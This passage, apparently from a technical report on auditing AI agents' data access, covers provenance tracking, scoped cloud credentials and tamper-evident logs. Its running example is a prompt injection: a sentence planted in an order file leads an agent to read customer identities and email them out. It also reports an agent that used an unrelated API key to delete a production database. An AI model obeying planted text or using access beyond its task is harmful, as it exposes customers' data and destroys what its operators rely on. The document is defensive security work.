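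CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, also separates the plan from the data. A model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, labels inputs by source, and checks each tool call against a policy. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), this catches cases that a sandbox would miss. For example, a sandbox that permits email will let through a plausible message containing stolen data, but CaMeL can refuse it because of where the data came from.

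*Operationalizing CaMeL* identifies Python itself as the weak point. A Python program can jump to different code when it hits an error, and it can inspect and alter itself as it runs, which makes it hard to prove where data can flow. The paper recommends a simpler, purpose-built language with plain conditions and loops that must end. The refund agent would have the same problem, since it does most of its reading through programs that the model has just written.

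### Looking for influence afterwards

NeuroTaint, described in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), examines a run after it has finished and doesn't block anything. It is designed to find which untrusted source reached which sensitive action, even when the agent reworded the text or acted on it without repeating it. It needs the tool calls with their arguments and results, the model's written reasoning, the memory operations, and a file listing which tools count as sources and which as sinks. In the refund task, reading an order file would be a source and sending an email would be a sink.

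For each sink, NeuroTaint takes the sources that the graph connects to it and applies a series of tests:

1. It searches for a unique marker that it had added to the source text when the agent read it.
2. It looks for shared wording. It divides the length of the longest common sequence by the length of the shorter text, and reports a match at 0.15 or more.
3. It compares meaning. Another model turns both texts into lists of numbers, and a similarity of 0.60 or more is a match.
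4. It repeats the comparison on small pieces of the source, in case one planted sentence sits in a long document.
5. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contain a real flow from source to sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model, took the majority result, and compared NeuroTaint with Fides.

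| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint correct | Fides correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied text directly | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| The agent reworded text over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Data crossed between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| The source changed the action but left no text in it | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other real flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 0 | 5 |
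| No flow, and the model could have known the content anyway | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other scenarios with no flow | 180 | 179 | 86 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its audit added a quarter of a second per run on average. Fides found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because Fides treats a possible path from source to sink as a reason for caution. That is sensible for preventing attacks, but it scores badly on a test of whether data really moved.

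NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the output merely shared a topic, and this is the result that matters most for the refund task. A report on refunds shares its topic with all 240 order files, so NeuroTaint would probably link the report to most of them, which would help the investigator about as much as the cautious method did. It should do better with the identity file, because names and dates of birth are distinctive and don't belong in a refund summary.

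False alarms would also be a bigger problem in daily use than in a benchmark where half the scenarios contain a flow. NeuroTaint raised an alarm in 8% of the scenarios without a flow. If only one case in 100 were a real flow and the error rates stayed the same, about nine in ten alarms would be false.

Two details of the test make its results less certain. Cai and colleagues used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies covered the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, then part of the low false-alarm rate comes from settings that a company couldn't choose in advance, since it wouldn't know which runs were safe. Going by the published prompt, the score for hidden influence also rests on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. Rerunning the agent would settle the question but take more computing. The correct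 answers come from how Cai and colleagues designed each scenario.

The marker is the most reliable of the five tests, and a company can use one without NeuroTaint. It can add a fictitious customer with a unique name to the identity file, then search reports and outgoing emails for that name. A match is strong evidence that content from the file got out, but the lack of a match proves little because the agent may have copied other rows.

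### Lineage in data warehouses

If the refund data were in a data warehouse (a database built for analysis), part of this problem would be much easier. Agents and analysts query a warehouse in SQL, and an SQL statement specifies how the output follows from the input. Lineage software can work out the links from the statement. Take this one:

```
CREATE TABLE q3_refunds AS
SELECT o.region, SUM(o.refund) AS total
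FROM orders o
JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.birth_year < 1960
GROUP BY o.region;
```

Table lineage links q3_refunds to both orders and customers. Column lineage shows that the region comes from orders.region and the total from orders.refund, so the new table contains no customer's year of birth. For this step, an investigator could name the columns that supplied the values instead of writing "possibly derived from the customer data".

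The year of birth still decided which orders went into the total, though it doesn't appear there itself. A planted sentence can likewise change an action without appearing in it. A company should check whether its lineage software records columns that are only used to filter or join rows. Column lineage also doesn't identify rows, so it can't show whether a particular customer's order was in the total.

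Warehouse lineage ends when the agent reads a result into the model's input. Suppose the agent runs a query, receives the total for the north and writes it back like this:

```
INSERT INTO refund_report VALUES ('North', 18250);
```

The statement contains no source table, so the lineage software can't find a source for that row. If the agent had calculated and stored the total in one statement, the software could have linked the row to its source. Companies that want usable lineage should have agents transform data inside the warehouse where possible and bring only small results into the conversation.

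### Copies in memory, indexes and sandboxes

Agents make copies of data that can later be used without going through the original file or the same conversation. The forward query from the identity file did not account for these uses.

| Where the copy is | What a later read looks like | What the company should keep with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | A request to the memory service | Source file, version and task ID |
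| Vector index | A search that returns passages of text | The same details for each passage |
| Sandbox disk | A program opening a local file | A hash of the file, and the task ID |

A vector index lets an agent search documents by meaning. Software splits each document into passages and stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If someone indexes the identity file, an agent can later retrieve a customer's address from the index, and the storage log will show no read of the file for that task. The search tool should log the ID of every passage it returns, because the search query alone doesn't identify the data that came back.

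Memory is harder to trace because agents rarely store an exact copy of what they read. An agent may shorten a document, merge several observations or infer a preference that nobody stated. Wang and colleagues recommend recording which of these the agent did, along with the source and the time. A note that a customer "prefers email" could be a quotation from an order file or a guess by the model, and someone checking it later needs to know which. None of the seven memory systems they rated fully supported checking a memory against the evidence behind it.

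NeuroTaint stores its labels next to the text saved in memory and reloads them in the next session. This worked in 28 of the 30 scenarios that crossed between sessions or agents. The method relies on every program in between keeping the labels. If someone exports the memories to a spreadsheet and loads them into a new system, the labels may be lost even though the text survives.

In a sandbox, an agent might download the identity file once and then open the local copy fifty times, but the storage log would have only one entry. Operating system labels, such as those in AgentLoupe, can follow the local copy while it stays on that machine. Deleting the sandbox after each task prevents later tasks from reading what earlier ones left behind, but the company has to first save the records it needs.

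A hash can link an exact copy to its original even if the agent renamed it, but changing a single character produces a different hash. The company therefore has to record the link to a summary or a reformatted table when the agent makes it. Without those links, if a customer asks the company to erase their data and it deletes their record in the identity file, their address may remain in an agent's memory. Agents could keep using that address, and the storage log would have no new entry for the identity file.

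## Separating storage and permissions by task

The refund agent could copy customers' addresses only because its credential let it open the identity file, which it did not need for the task. If a company writes down what each task needs and gives the agent access to little else, less data can leak and investigators have far fewer log entries to judge.

### Comparing the task scope with the reads

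Let S be the set of files that the task scope lists for reading, and A the set of files that the agent read. The reads to examine are those in A but not in S:

```
S      = 240 third-quarter order files
A      = the same 240 files and customers/identity.csv
A − S  = customers/identity.csv
```

If nobody declared a scope, S is undefined, and the investigator can only compare the reads with the permissions. Suppose the shared reporting account can read all two million files the company stores. If the investigator uses those files as S, A − S is empty and all 241 reads look authorised.

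The same comparison works for writes. The scope allowed one new report and the agent wrote one, so the two match. A scope meant to cover the email also has to list the permitted recipients, because the email was not a write to storage.

The reverse difference, S − A, is also useful because it contains the files that the task needed but the agent never opened. If the agent had read only 180 of the order files, the report's totals would probably be too low.

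An empty A − S doesn't prove that the agent did nothing wrong. The planted sentence was in one of the 240 files inside the scope, so the agent could have emailed order data without opening anything outside it.

A company can declare S without enforcing it. To enforce it, the company has to narrow P, the set of files the credential can open. A request then has one of three results.

| The file is | The storage service | The investigator finds |
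|---|---|---|
| In S and in P | Allows the read | An expected read |
| In P but not in S | Allows the read | A read to examine |
| Outside P | Refuses the read | A refused request, if the log kept it |

Under the shared account, a search for refused requests found none. If P equals S, the same search finds one refused request, for the identity file, and no customer data reaches the model. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* includes a ready-made query for refused requests, which carry an error code such as AccessDenied.

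CloudTrail doesn't record every refused request. AWS notes that it omits requests with invalid credentials, so a leftover process that keeps trying an expired credential may leave no entry. It also omits S3 requests blocked by a VPC endpoint policy, which controls a private network route into S3 and is often used to restrict what an isolated machine can reach. A company that wants to see what its agents tried to open should therefore let the requests reach S3 and use the agents' own permissions to deny them.

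### Two million files or 240

A credential for 240 files exposes 0.012% of what the shared account exposes, or about one file in 8,300.

Shortening the broad credential's life reduces exposure much less than replacing it with the narrow credential, which exposes 240 files however long it lasts. At 1,000 reads a second, someone with a stolen copy of the broad credential could fetch all two million files in about 33 minutes, well within the one hour that AWS role credentials last by default. Cutting the session to the minimum of 15 minutes would still leave time to fetch 900,000.

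The number of files is only a rough measure of harm. Adding the identity file to the scope would increase the count by 0.4% but would expose every customer's date of birth.

### Ways to separate the data

A company can separate data by task where it is stored, in the agent's credential, on the machine that runs the agent, or when the agent's changes reach the main copy.

| Means | What it prevents | What it makes visible | Main cost |
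|---|---|---|---|
| Separate buckets | Reading customer files with a credential for orders | Refused requests, by bucket | Moving or copying files |
| Prefixes | The same, within one bucket | Refused requests for other prefixes | File names have to follow the way tasks divide the data |
| Access points | Reads outside the access point's policy, if no direct route remains | The access point's name in each entry | Another policy to create and delete |
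| Session policy | Reads and writes that the role allows but the task does not need | Refused requests under the task ID | A service that writes a policy for each task |
| S3 Access Grants | Reads and writes outside the requested target | Refusals of data and of credentials | A separate credential for each target |
| Isolated runtime | Later tasks finding leftover files or keys | The files and connections of one task | Start-up time, and lost records if nobody exports them |
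| Data branch | Unreviewed changes reaching the main data | Every change, before it takes effect | Review time and merge conflicts |

### Buckets, prefixes and access points

AWS allows 10,000 buckets per account by default and up to a million on request, according to AWS guidance on keeping different customers' data apart. A company that created a bucket for each of its 10,000 daily tasks would reach the default limit on the first day unless it deleted old ones. Buckets are better for separating kinds of data, such as orders and customer identities.

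For a few sensitive tasks, a bucket with copies of the input files can still be worthwhile. The copies preserve exactly what the agent could read, even if someone later overwrites the originals.

A prefix is the beginning of a file's name, such as "orders/2026-q3/". One line in a policy can cover all the files that share a prefix. This works for the refund report if that prefix covers only the 240 files. It would not work for a task on one region's orders across several years, because the names group the files by date.

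An access point is a named endpoint for a bucket, with its own policy. AWS's *Monitoring and logging access points* shows that CloudTrail entries for requests made through an access point include its name. If the company created an access point called refund-7f3a, the log entry for each read through it would include the task ID in both the access point name and the session name.

The access point restricts only requests made through it, according to Dendron's *Working with access points*, a copy of AWS's guide. If RefundAgentRole can also open the bucket directly, the agent can still read the identity file that way, so the company has to remove the direct permission.

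AWS's *Access points naming rules, restrictions, and limitations* gives a default maximum of 10,000 access points per account in each Region, and a maximum of 20 KB for each policy. A policy that lists 240 files individually has room for about 85 characters per file, which full S3 names can easily exceed. Naming a prefix instead of each file avoids this problem.

### Narrowing the credential

When the issuing service assumes RefundAgentRole for a task, it can pass a session policy in the same call, which limits that one session:

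```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-data/orders/2026-q3/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-reports/refund-7f3a/*" } ] }
```

The session's permissions are the intersection of the role's policy and the session policy, according to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, so a session policy can remove permissions but not add them. The role can therefore cover every refund task, while each session gets only the permissions its task needs.

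The policy can't list all 240 files, because AWS limits a passed policy to 2,048 characters and even the shortest possible S3 names would take 5,040 (240 × 21). The service can instead attach up to ten stored policies of 6,144 characters each, which leaves about 256 characters per file. But a prefix is simpler here too, because someone has to create the stored policies beforehand and the session token has its own size limit.

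AWS can issue a separate session for each task without creating a bottleneck. By default, it accepts 600 session requests a second per account and Region, and 10,000 tasks a day would average about one request every nine seconds.

When a sub-agent assumes another role, AWS applies the new role's permissions and ignores those of the session that made the call. If the file-reading sub-agent assumes ReaderRole, it gets everything ReaderRole allows unless its runtime passes the session policy again. The source identity would still carry the analyst's name, so every excess read could be attributed correctly in the log, but this would not prevent those reads.

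The issuing service should store each session policy with its task ID, as evidence of the permissions in force.

### S3 Access Grants and its equivalents

With S3 Access Grants, the company keeps a list of grants instead of writing a policy for each session. AWS's *S3 Access Grants concepts* describes how it works:

1. An administrator registers a location, such as a bucket, and links it to a role that can open it.
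2. The administrator creates a grant, which gives a program, a person or a group permission to read, write or do both in part of that location.
3. A program asks for a credential for a particular target.
4. If a grant matches, S3 Access Grants assumes the location's role and returns a credential narrowed to part of its data. If none matches, it refuses.

The default setting can undo the narrowing. Suppose the refund agent has a grant for everything under "orders/". AWS's *Request access to Amazon S3 data through S3 Access Grants* explains what each request would return:

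| Target in the request | Privilege setting | What the credential opens |
|---|---|---|
| orders/2026-q3/* | Default | Everything under orders/ |
| orders/2026-q3/* | Minimal | The third-quarter files |
| orders/2026-q3/ | Minimal | Only an object with exactly that name, which rarely exists |

The task works normally with the default setting, so nobody is likely to notice that the credential covers years of orders. The missing asterisk in the last row causes an immediate failure, which an engineer will fix.

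The service that issues the task ID should also request this credential. If the agent's runtime can request it, the agent may be able to ask for access to anything within its grants.

Access Grants also changes the log entry, which won't contain RefundAgentRole because S3 receives the read under the location's role. However, the response to the credential request includes an access key ID, which CloudTrail records with each read. If the issuing service saves that ID with the task ID, the joining program can match each read to its task exactly.

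When a request includes both an employee's directory identity and a program's role, AWS applies the more restrictive of their grants. For example, if an analyst with access to all orders uses an agent limited to one quarter's orders, the credential covers only that quarter. If the agent used her login instead, it would have access to all orders.

AWS allows 100,000 grants in each Region of an account. A company that ran 10,000 tasks a day and created a new grant for each would reach that limit in ten days if it never deleted any. It could avoid this by keeping a few lasting grants and making Minimal requests for each task.

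Google Cloud and Azure can narrow access in similar ways. On Google Cloud, a Credential Access Boundary restricts a short-lived token to particular buckets or prefixes. On Azure, a company can issue a user delegation SAS for one container or file. This SAS relies on an Entra identity instead of the storage account's key.

### A runtime for one task

A narrow credential doesn't help if the agent finds a broader one. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles* recounts how, in April 2026, a coding agent working for the company PocketOS in a test environment hit a credential error, found an API key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the production database and its backups in nine seconds. A session policy on the agent's own credential would not have applied to that key.

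An isolated runtime is a fresh container or virtual machine that holds only the agent's program and the task's credential, so the agent can't find old keys there. When the task ends, the company deletes the runtime and any order files the agent downloaded to it.

Deleting the machine does not cancel the agent's credential. If the agent sent a copy elsewhere, that copy works until it expires or someone revokes it. Revoking the credential may not stop the agent either, if its session is still active. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* points out that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need longer to end the agent's session. The company has to both revoke the credential and end the session.

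Isolation doesn't cover the agent's memory if a separate service stores it.

### Reviewing writes on a branch

Some tasks have to change data that other people use. A branch gives the agent a version it can change without affecting anyone else. lakeFS can branch files in object storage, Apache Iceberg can branch tables in a data lake, and several Postgres services can branch a whole database.

Creating a branch takes little time or space because it starts by pointing to the same stored blocks as the main version. When the agent changes something, the system uses copy-on-write: it writes a new block for the branch and leaves the original unchanged. In a data lake, the block is often a whole file of rows, so correcting one row can mean storing thousands of rows again.

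Suppose the company asks the agent to correct the reason codes on 40 refunds, and the agent's branch then differs from the main version in 43 rows. The write scope covers 40 of them, so a reviewer can examine the other three before anyone else sees the change. With ordinary write access, those three errors might have reached next month's report before anyone noticed.

If the gym assistant had changed the waiting list on a branch, someone could have rejected the change. But customers usually can't branch the database behind a booking service, or behind most other business applications that agents use.

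Branches don't limit what the agent can read. A branch of the company's database includes the customer table, so the agent can still read every date of birth and put it in an email. Merging can also be a lot of work. If another program changes the same rows during the review, someone has to decide which version to keep. Some database services create branches but leave the company to apply the changes to the main version.

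### When nobody can list the files beforehand

All this assumes that someone can declare S before the run, a difficulty Booth and colleagues left open. The scope for "report on third-quarter refunds" is easy to write. But if the analyst asks why refunds rose, the agent may need delivery records, supplier contracts or something nobody thought of. If the scope is too narrow, the agent will fail or miss the real cause.

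Request-based widening starts with a narrow scope and lets the agent request more access. When S3 denies access to the identity file, the runtime sends the file's name and the agent's reason to a rule or a person outside the agent. If the request is approved, the issuing service opens a new session under the same task ID with a wider policy.

The scope then depends on the time. The investigator has to compare each read with the scope in force at that moment:

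```
examine a read of file x at time t  if  x is not in S(t)
```

Approval takes time, and people who receive many requests may stop reading them carefully. The agent's reason for a request may also come from an attacker. After reading the planted sentence, the model could plausibly explain why a refund report needs customer identities. The approver should check whether the analyst's original request requires the file and give the agent's explanation little weight.

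Another approach is to allow broad reads and narrow writes. The agent can read all the financial data but can write to only one folder and cannot send anything outside the company. This works well for open-ended questions about data that the analyst and her colleagues may already see. It works poorly for the identity file, because A − S shrinks as S grows, and the audit will not flag a read of the file if the scope includes it. The protection also depends on blocking every route by which data could leave, including a report in a shared folder.

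A company can also base a task's scope on earlier runs. It collects the files that past refund tasks read, turns them into patterns such as "orders for the quarter in question", and uses those patterns to set the scope for later refund tasks. Someone has to review the patterns, because otherwise an unnecessary read of the identity file in an earlier run would become part of the normal scope.

Permissions based on past runs can easily miss rare needs. If one run in 50 needs a certain file, there is about a 67% chance (0.98^20) that none of 20 independent past runs needed it. Such permissions therefore work best when the agent can request more access, so that an unusual run doesn't fail.

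The objection is weak for routine jobs such as the refund report, because a prefix and one output folder cover the whole task and the company loses almost nothing by enforcing those limits. It is much stronger for open investigations, where the best a company can do may be to keep a few highly sensitive files outside every scope unless a person approves access.

### Default accounts and standing access

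Many agents start with far more access than either kind of task needs. *Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, examined Agent Engine, Google Cloud's managed service for running agents. By default, agents there ran under a Google-managed account, called a service agent, that could read every Cloud Storage bucket in the customer's project. Someone who took control of one agent could use that account to read all of those buckets.

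After Unit 42 reported this, Google revised its documentation to explain how the platform uses such accounts. Google recommends replacing the default account with a service account that the customer creates and limits. When the security company XM Cyber reported related weaknesses in Google's AI platform, Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Both security companies sell products for this kind of problem, but Google's own advice to replace the default account supports the main point.

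The default account also weakens the audit because it belongs to a project and a product, so several agents in one project can share it, as the three reporting programs share theirs. Companies using Agent Engine should check which account each agent runs under and what that account can read, since defaults can change.

Surveys suggest that broad, lasting access is common. The identity security vendor Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees at organisations with at least 500 staff in eight countries. Help Net Security reports that 42% of the leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's or agent's access when a session ended. Clubic reports that in about half of cases, the agent worked with the permissions of the person who launched it. Those permissions may include access that an employee has built up over years in several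 jobs.

Of the leaders, 99.7% said they had a formal policy on what data AI could access, and 87% said an AI tool or agent had gone beyond its intended scope to reach sensitive data in the past year. Clubic adds that about three quarters of that 87% had confirmed it, or roughly 65% of all the leaders. These are respondents' own judgements, and an organisation that never declared a scope for a task can't reliably tell whether an agent exceeded it.

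*New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), another vendor survey, from Cequence Security, found a similar gap between belief and practice. Of the IT and security leaders surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

Both vendors sell tools that restrict access, so they benefit from alarming numbers. The shortage of tools may still be real. In a separate survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, published in March, Delinea (2026) found that 59% of organisations lacked viable alternatives to standing privileged access for agents and other software. At least for files in S3, session policies, which any role can use, already provide an alternative.

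Abandoned projects are a simpler problem. Cequence Security reports that organisations had paused or dropped 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of those agents had real credentials that nobody removed. No remaining task justifies a read with such a credential, so S is empty and the company should examine every entry under that credential, although deleting it takes less work.

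## Keeping audit records intact, private and available

The refund investigation depends heavily on one log entry, the read of the identity file at 10:42:07. Anyone who can edit the log bucket could delete that entry or change the file name in it to that of an order file. Comparing the log with the task scope would then no longer reveal the improper read. An intruder might do this, or the engineer who gave the agent too much access.

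A tamper-evident log makes changes to its records detectable but does not prevent them. It usually relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit value that changes whenever the data does.

### A chain of three entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
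```

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

A toy hash function shows what happens when someone edits an entry. Suppose each entry is a file number and the starting hash, h_0, is 0. Each new hash is the remainder when (31 × the previous hash + the file number) is divided by 997.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 301 to 58 |
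|---|---|---|
| 1. Read order file 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 2. Read identity file 301 | 31 × 57 + 301 = 2,068, remainder 74 | 31 × 57 + 58 = 1,825, remainder 828 |
| 3. Write report 412 | 31 × 74 + 412 = 2,706, remainder 712 | 31 × 828 + 412 = 26,080, remainder 158 |

If the editor changes only the file number, the check fails at entry 2, because the stored hash is 74 but the calculation gives 828. Storing 828 there moves the failure to entry 3. But the editor can also replace 712 with 158, and then the whole log is consistent again. Only someone who saved 712 elsewhere can detect the change.

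Deleting entry 3 would also leave a consistent log of two entries, so a chain is weak protection if the attacker controls its only copy.

The toy function is easy to cheat because file number 1,298 also gives a remainder of 74. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same hash.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these weaknesses on a synthetic log of 10,000 agent events. They edited and deleted events at ten positions. The hash chain revealed the change at nine and missed it at the last event, which has no successor. They also created forks, which are two versions of a log that share a beginning and then diverge. Each version was consistent, so they could detect a fork only by comparing the log with hashes published outside the system.

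### Merkle trees and short proofs

Hash chains are also slow to check. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that proving one random entry belongs to a chain of 80 million could take 800 MB of data, because the proof has to include every later entry or its hash. Their tree-based log needed about 3 KB for the same proof.

They started from a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. With eight entries it looks like this:

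```
                   root
           A                 B
       C       D         E       F
     h1 h2   h3 h4     h5 h6   h7 h8
```

Suppose the identity file read is entry 3 and the investigator has a trusted copy of the root. The log's operator supplies the entry and three hashes, h4, C and B. The investigator then:

1. hashes the entry to get h3
2. combines h3 with h4 to get D
3. combines C with D to get A
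4. combines A with B and compares the result with the trusted root.

If the root computed from the proof matches the log's root, the entry was in the log that the root represents. The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds one level, so a log of n entries needs about log2(n) hashes. A million entries need 20 hashes, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and with SHA-256 these take up 640 bytes.

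Crosby and Wallach also designed proofs that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. An auditor saves yesterday's root and asks the operator to prove that the new root covers the same earlier entries. This check would expose a fork or a rewritten history, but only if someone runs it. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can alter the entries under it.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. In 2009, the prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, about 30 times the average rate in the example of 5 million reads a day.

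### Protecting a CloudTrail log

AWS customers can use CloudTrail's built-in chain for their cloud logs instead of building one. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that CloudTrail delivers a digest file every hour, containing the names and hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest, so an intruder who rewrites a log file can't produce a valid digest to match.

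The validate-logs command checks the latest digest in a chosen period, then the log files it lists, then the previous digest, and so on back to the start of the period. AWS says this detects whether log or digest files have been changed or deleted, but the command checks only log files that a digest lists.

According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, validation is on by default for trails created in the console, but the customer has to turn it on for trails created on the command line. The digests begin about an hour after the customer turns it on, so turning it on after an incident does not protect the earlier files.

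Validation can prove that a file is missing but can't restore it. Write-once storage prevents the deletion. S3 provides this through Object Lock, which blocks deletion of an object version until a set date. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode nobody can, including the account's root user, so a company should be sure of the retention period before choosing this mode.

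The log bucket should be in a separate account that the agent's operators cannot administer. Ideally, CloudTrail should deliver there directly, because the validation command checks that each digest is where CloudTrail delivered it (AWS documents the exact comparison). Digests copied to a safer bucket later will fail the standard check.

The trail's settings need the same protection. If an engineer switches off data events for ten minutes, every digest will still be valid, because CloudTrail never logged the data events from those minutes. The investigator should search the management events for changes to the trail before relying on a successful validation.

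Hash chains, Merkle trees and digests show whether someone altered a stored entry, but not whether the log contains every event or whether an entry was true when a program wrote it. If a bug in the refund agent's runtime records the analyst's address as the email's recipient, the incorrect entry will still pass every hash check. Comparing the agent's trace with the email service's log could expose the mistake.

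### An audit trail for the model's whole history

Some of the facts an investigator needs predate the task, such as who approved the agent and which prompt template was live. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single log for these. Their design has three layers:

- The capture layer collects events from training, deployment and monitoring software. It also records human decisions, such as approvals and risk waivers, with the owner and the reason.
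- The store layer puts all events in one append-only log and links them with hashes.
- The use layer lets an auditor verify the chain, rebuild a timeline and export evidence.

The paper implements part of this as a small Python library. The library writes each event on one line of a text file, with a SHA-256 hash computed from the event's content and the previous hash. For a request to a running model, it records the path, the delay, hashes of the request and response, and optionally a short preview that the developer can redact by default. A verifier recalculates the chain of hashes and reports the position of the first mismatch.

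Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements of speed or storage. They illustrate the design with two invented scenarios, a mortgage chatbot and a tool that drafts clinical notes. The paper therefore shows that the library can be built and connected to common software, but not that it helps investigators.

Contrary to another of their claims, replaying the chain with the library's file alone can't confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Anyone with write access could recalculate the chain or remove its last lines, as in the toy example. The full design allows for signatures and outside timestamps, and a company should require at least one of them.

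The trail's common fields include IDs for the model, dataset and deployment but not for the task, so the refund agent's runtime would have to record the task ID, refund-7f3a, in the free-form details.

### Signed and attested agent traces

A signature shows which key signed a record, so its value depends on who holds the key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the runtime signs one receipt for each tool call, covering the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. If the refund agent's model reports five orders from a search and the receipt records three, the company can see that the report is wrong, but whoever controls the runtime can sign a false receipt.

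*NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a whole agent session. It adds a trusted timestamp and enters each session in a Merkle log, which makes the record harder to replace later. The sealed content still comes from software that the agent's operator runs.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, moves the signature to the service that the agent calls. In this protocol, Sello, an email service would do the following after the refund agent sent its summary:

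1. It writes a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the response.
2. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. The owner's public key comes from the signed token that the agent presented, so the agent can't substitute another key.
3. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own key and publishes it in a public Merkle log.

The owner later looks up the receipts by a hash of the agent's token. The agent's operator can't forge a receipt without a service's key. CloudTrail digests offer something similar for files in S3, since AWS writes and signs the digests. Sello would be most useful for the many business applications that give customers no signed record.

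Creating a Sello receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and the signed envelope takes up 467 bytes. For 150 million reads in 30 days, receipts would need about 19 hours of processor time and 65 GiB of storage, excluding the public log. Figuera acknowledges that the main problem is adoption, since no services use the protocol and they have no strong reason to. A log operator could also withhold some of the matching receipts, and the owner could not detect this from the valid ones.

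A valid signature doesn't prove which software produced a record. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that an operator could swap the model or disable a safety filter and still sign well-formed records. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a security chip measure the software as it loads and sign the measurements, which a separate verifier then compares with approved values. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, can provide similar evidence that a program is running unmodified.

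Sokolov combined the two kinds of evidence. The chip signs its measurements together with a hash of the agent's recorded outcome and a random number from the verifier that prevents reuse of old evidence. In the test, the protocol detected a simulated swap of the model, a replayed signature and a forged outcome. The chip was emulated in software and the "model" was a stand-in value, so the test demonstrates the protocol but not its security on real hardware.

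As with a SPIFFE certificate, the planted sentence in the refund case would not have made the attestation invalid.

| System | Extra data per record | Processing time | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | 240 bytes more than a plain log | 27 microseconds more than a plain log | Mostly synthetic events |
| Sello | 467 bytes | 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to verify | Laptop with a mock public log |
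| Actions with Receipts | 1,876 bytes | 0.19 ms to write, 0.47 ms to verify | Whole agent runs |

The last row comes from *Actions with Receipts* (2026), which reports that receipts take 16.9% more storage than an ordinary trace. Replaying a run took nearly 17 seconds, so checking a receipt is much faster than replaying the agent.

Bindschaedler and colleagues report that Agent Flight Recorder takes 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for their plain log. Publishing hashes on a blockchain is the expensive part. At their estimate of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, publishing hashes for 150 million events would cost about $3,400, compared with $150 to deliver the CloudTrail entries. Publishing one hash per 1,000 events instead of one per 100 would cut the blockchain cost to about $340.

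They see public blockchains as useful when two organisations are in a dispute and have not agreed on a neutral record keeper. They consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Most companies should start with that combination. These methods are not yet common practice, at least in research, where Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces.

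### When the log contains the data it protects

The trace most useful for explaining the refund case also creates a privacy problem. If the agent's second program printed rows from the identity file, full content capture stores another copy of those customers' names and dates of birth. Engineers without access to the identity file may be able to read this copy in the monitoring system, and write-once storage makes it hard to delete.

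A company can reduce this risk by keeping less than the full text, but it should first decide what an investigator will need to prove.

| What the log keeps | What an investigator can prove | What they can't prove | What personal data remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | The planted sentence reached the model, and the email did or did not contain a date of birth | That the sentence caused the email, without replaying the run | Everything the agent read or wrote |
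| Hashes | A surviving copy of the email is exactly the recorded text | What a text said if nobody kept it | Little to read directly, but short values are easy to guess |
| References | Which file version the agent read, and its contents if that version still exists | The contents after someone deletes that version | Names in file paths, and the original file |
| Redacted text | The planted sentence was present, if redaction left it alone, and the email contained a date of birth | Whose date of birth it was | Anything the redaction software missed |

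Hashing a date of birth on its own offers almost no protection, because a century contains about 36,500 dates and a laptop can hash them all in well under a second. A keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute, prevents this guessing as long as the key stays secret. If the whole conversation is hashed as one unit, a single altered character stops all of it from matching, so the runtime should hash each tool result and message separately.

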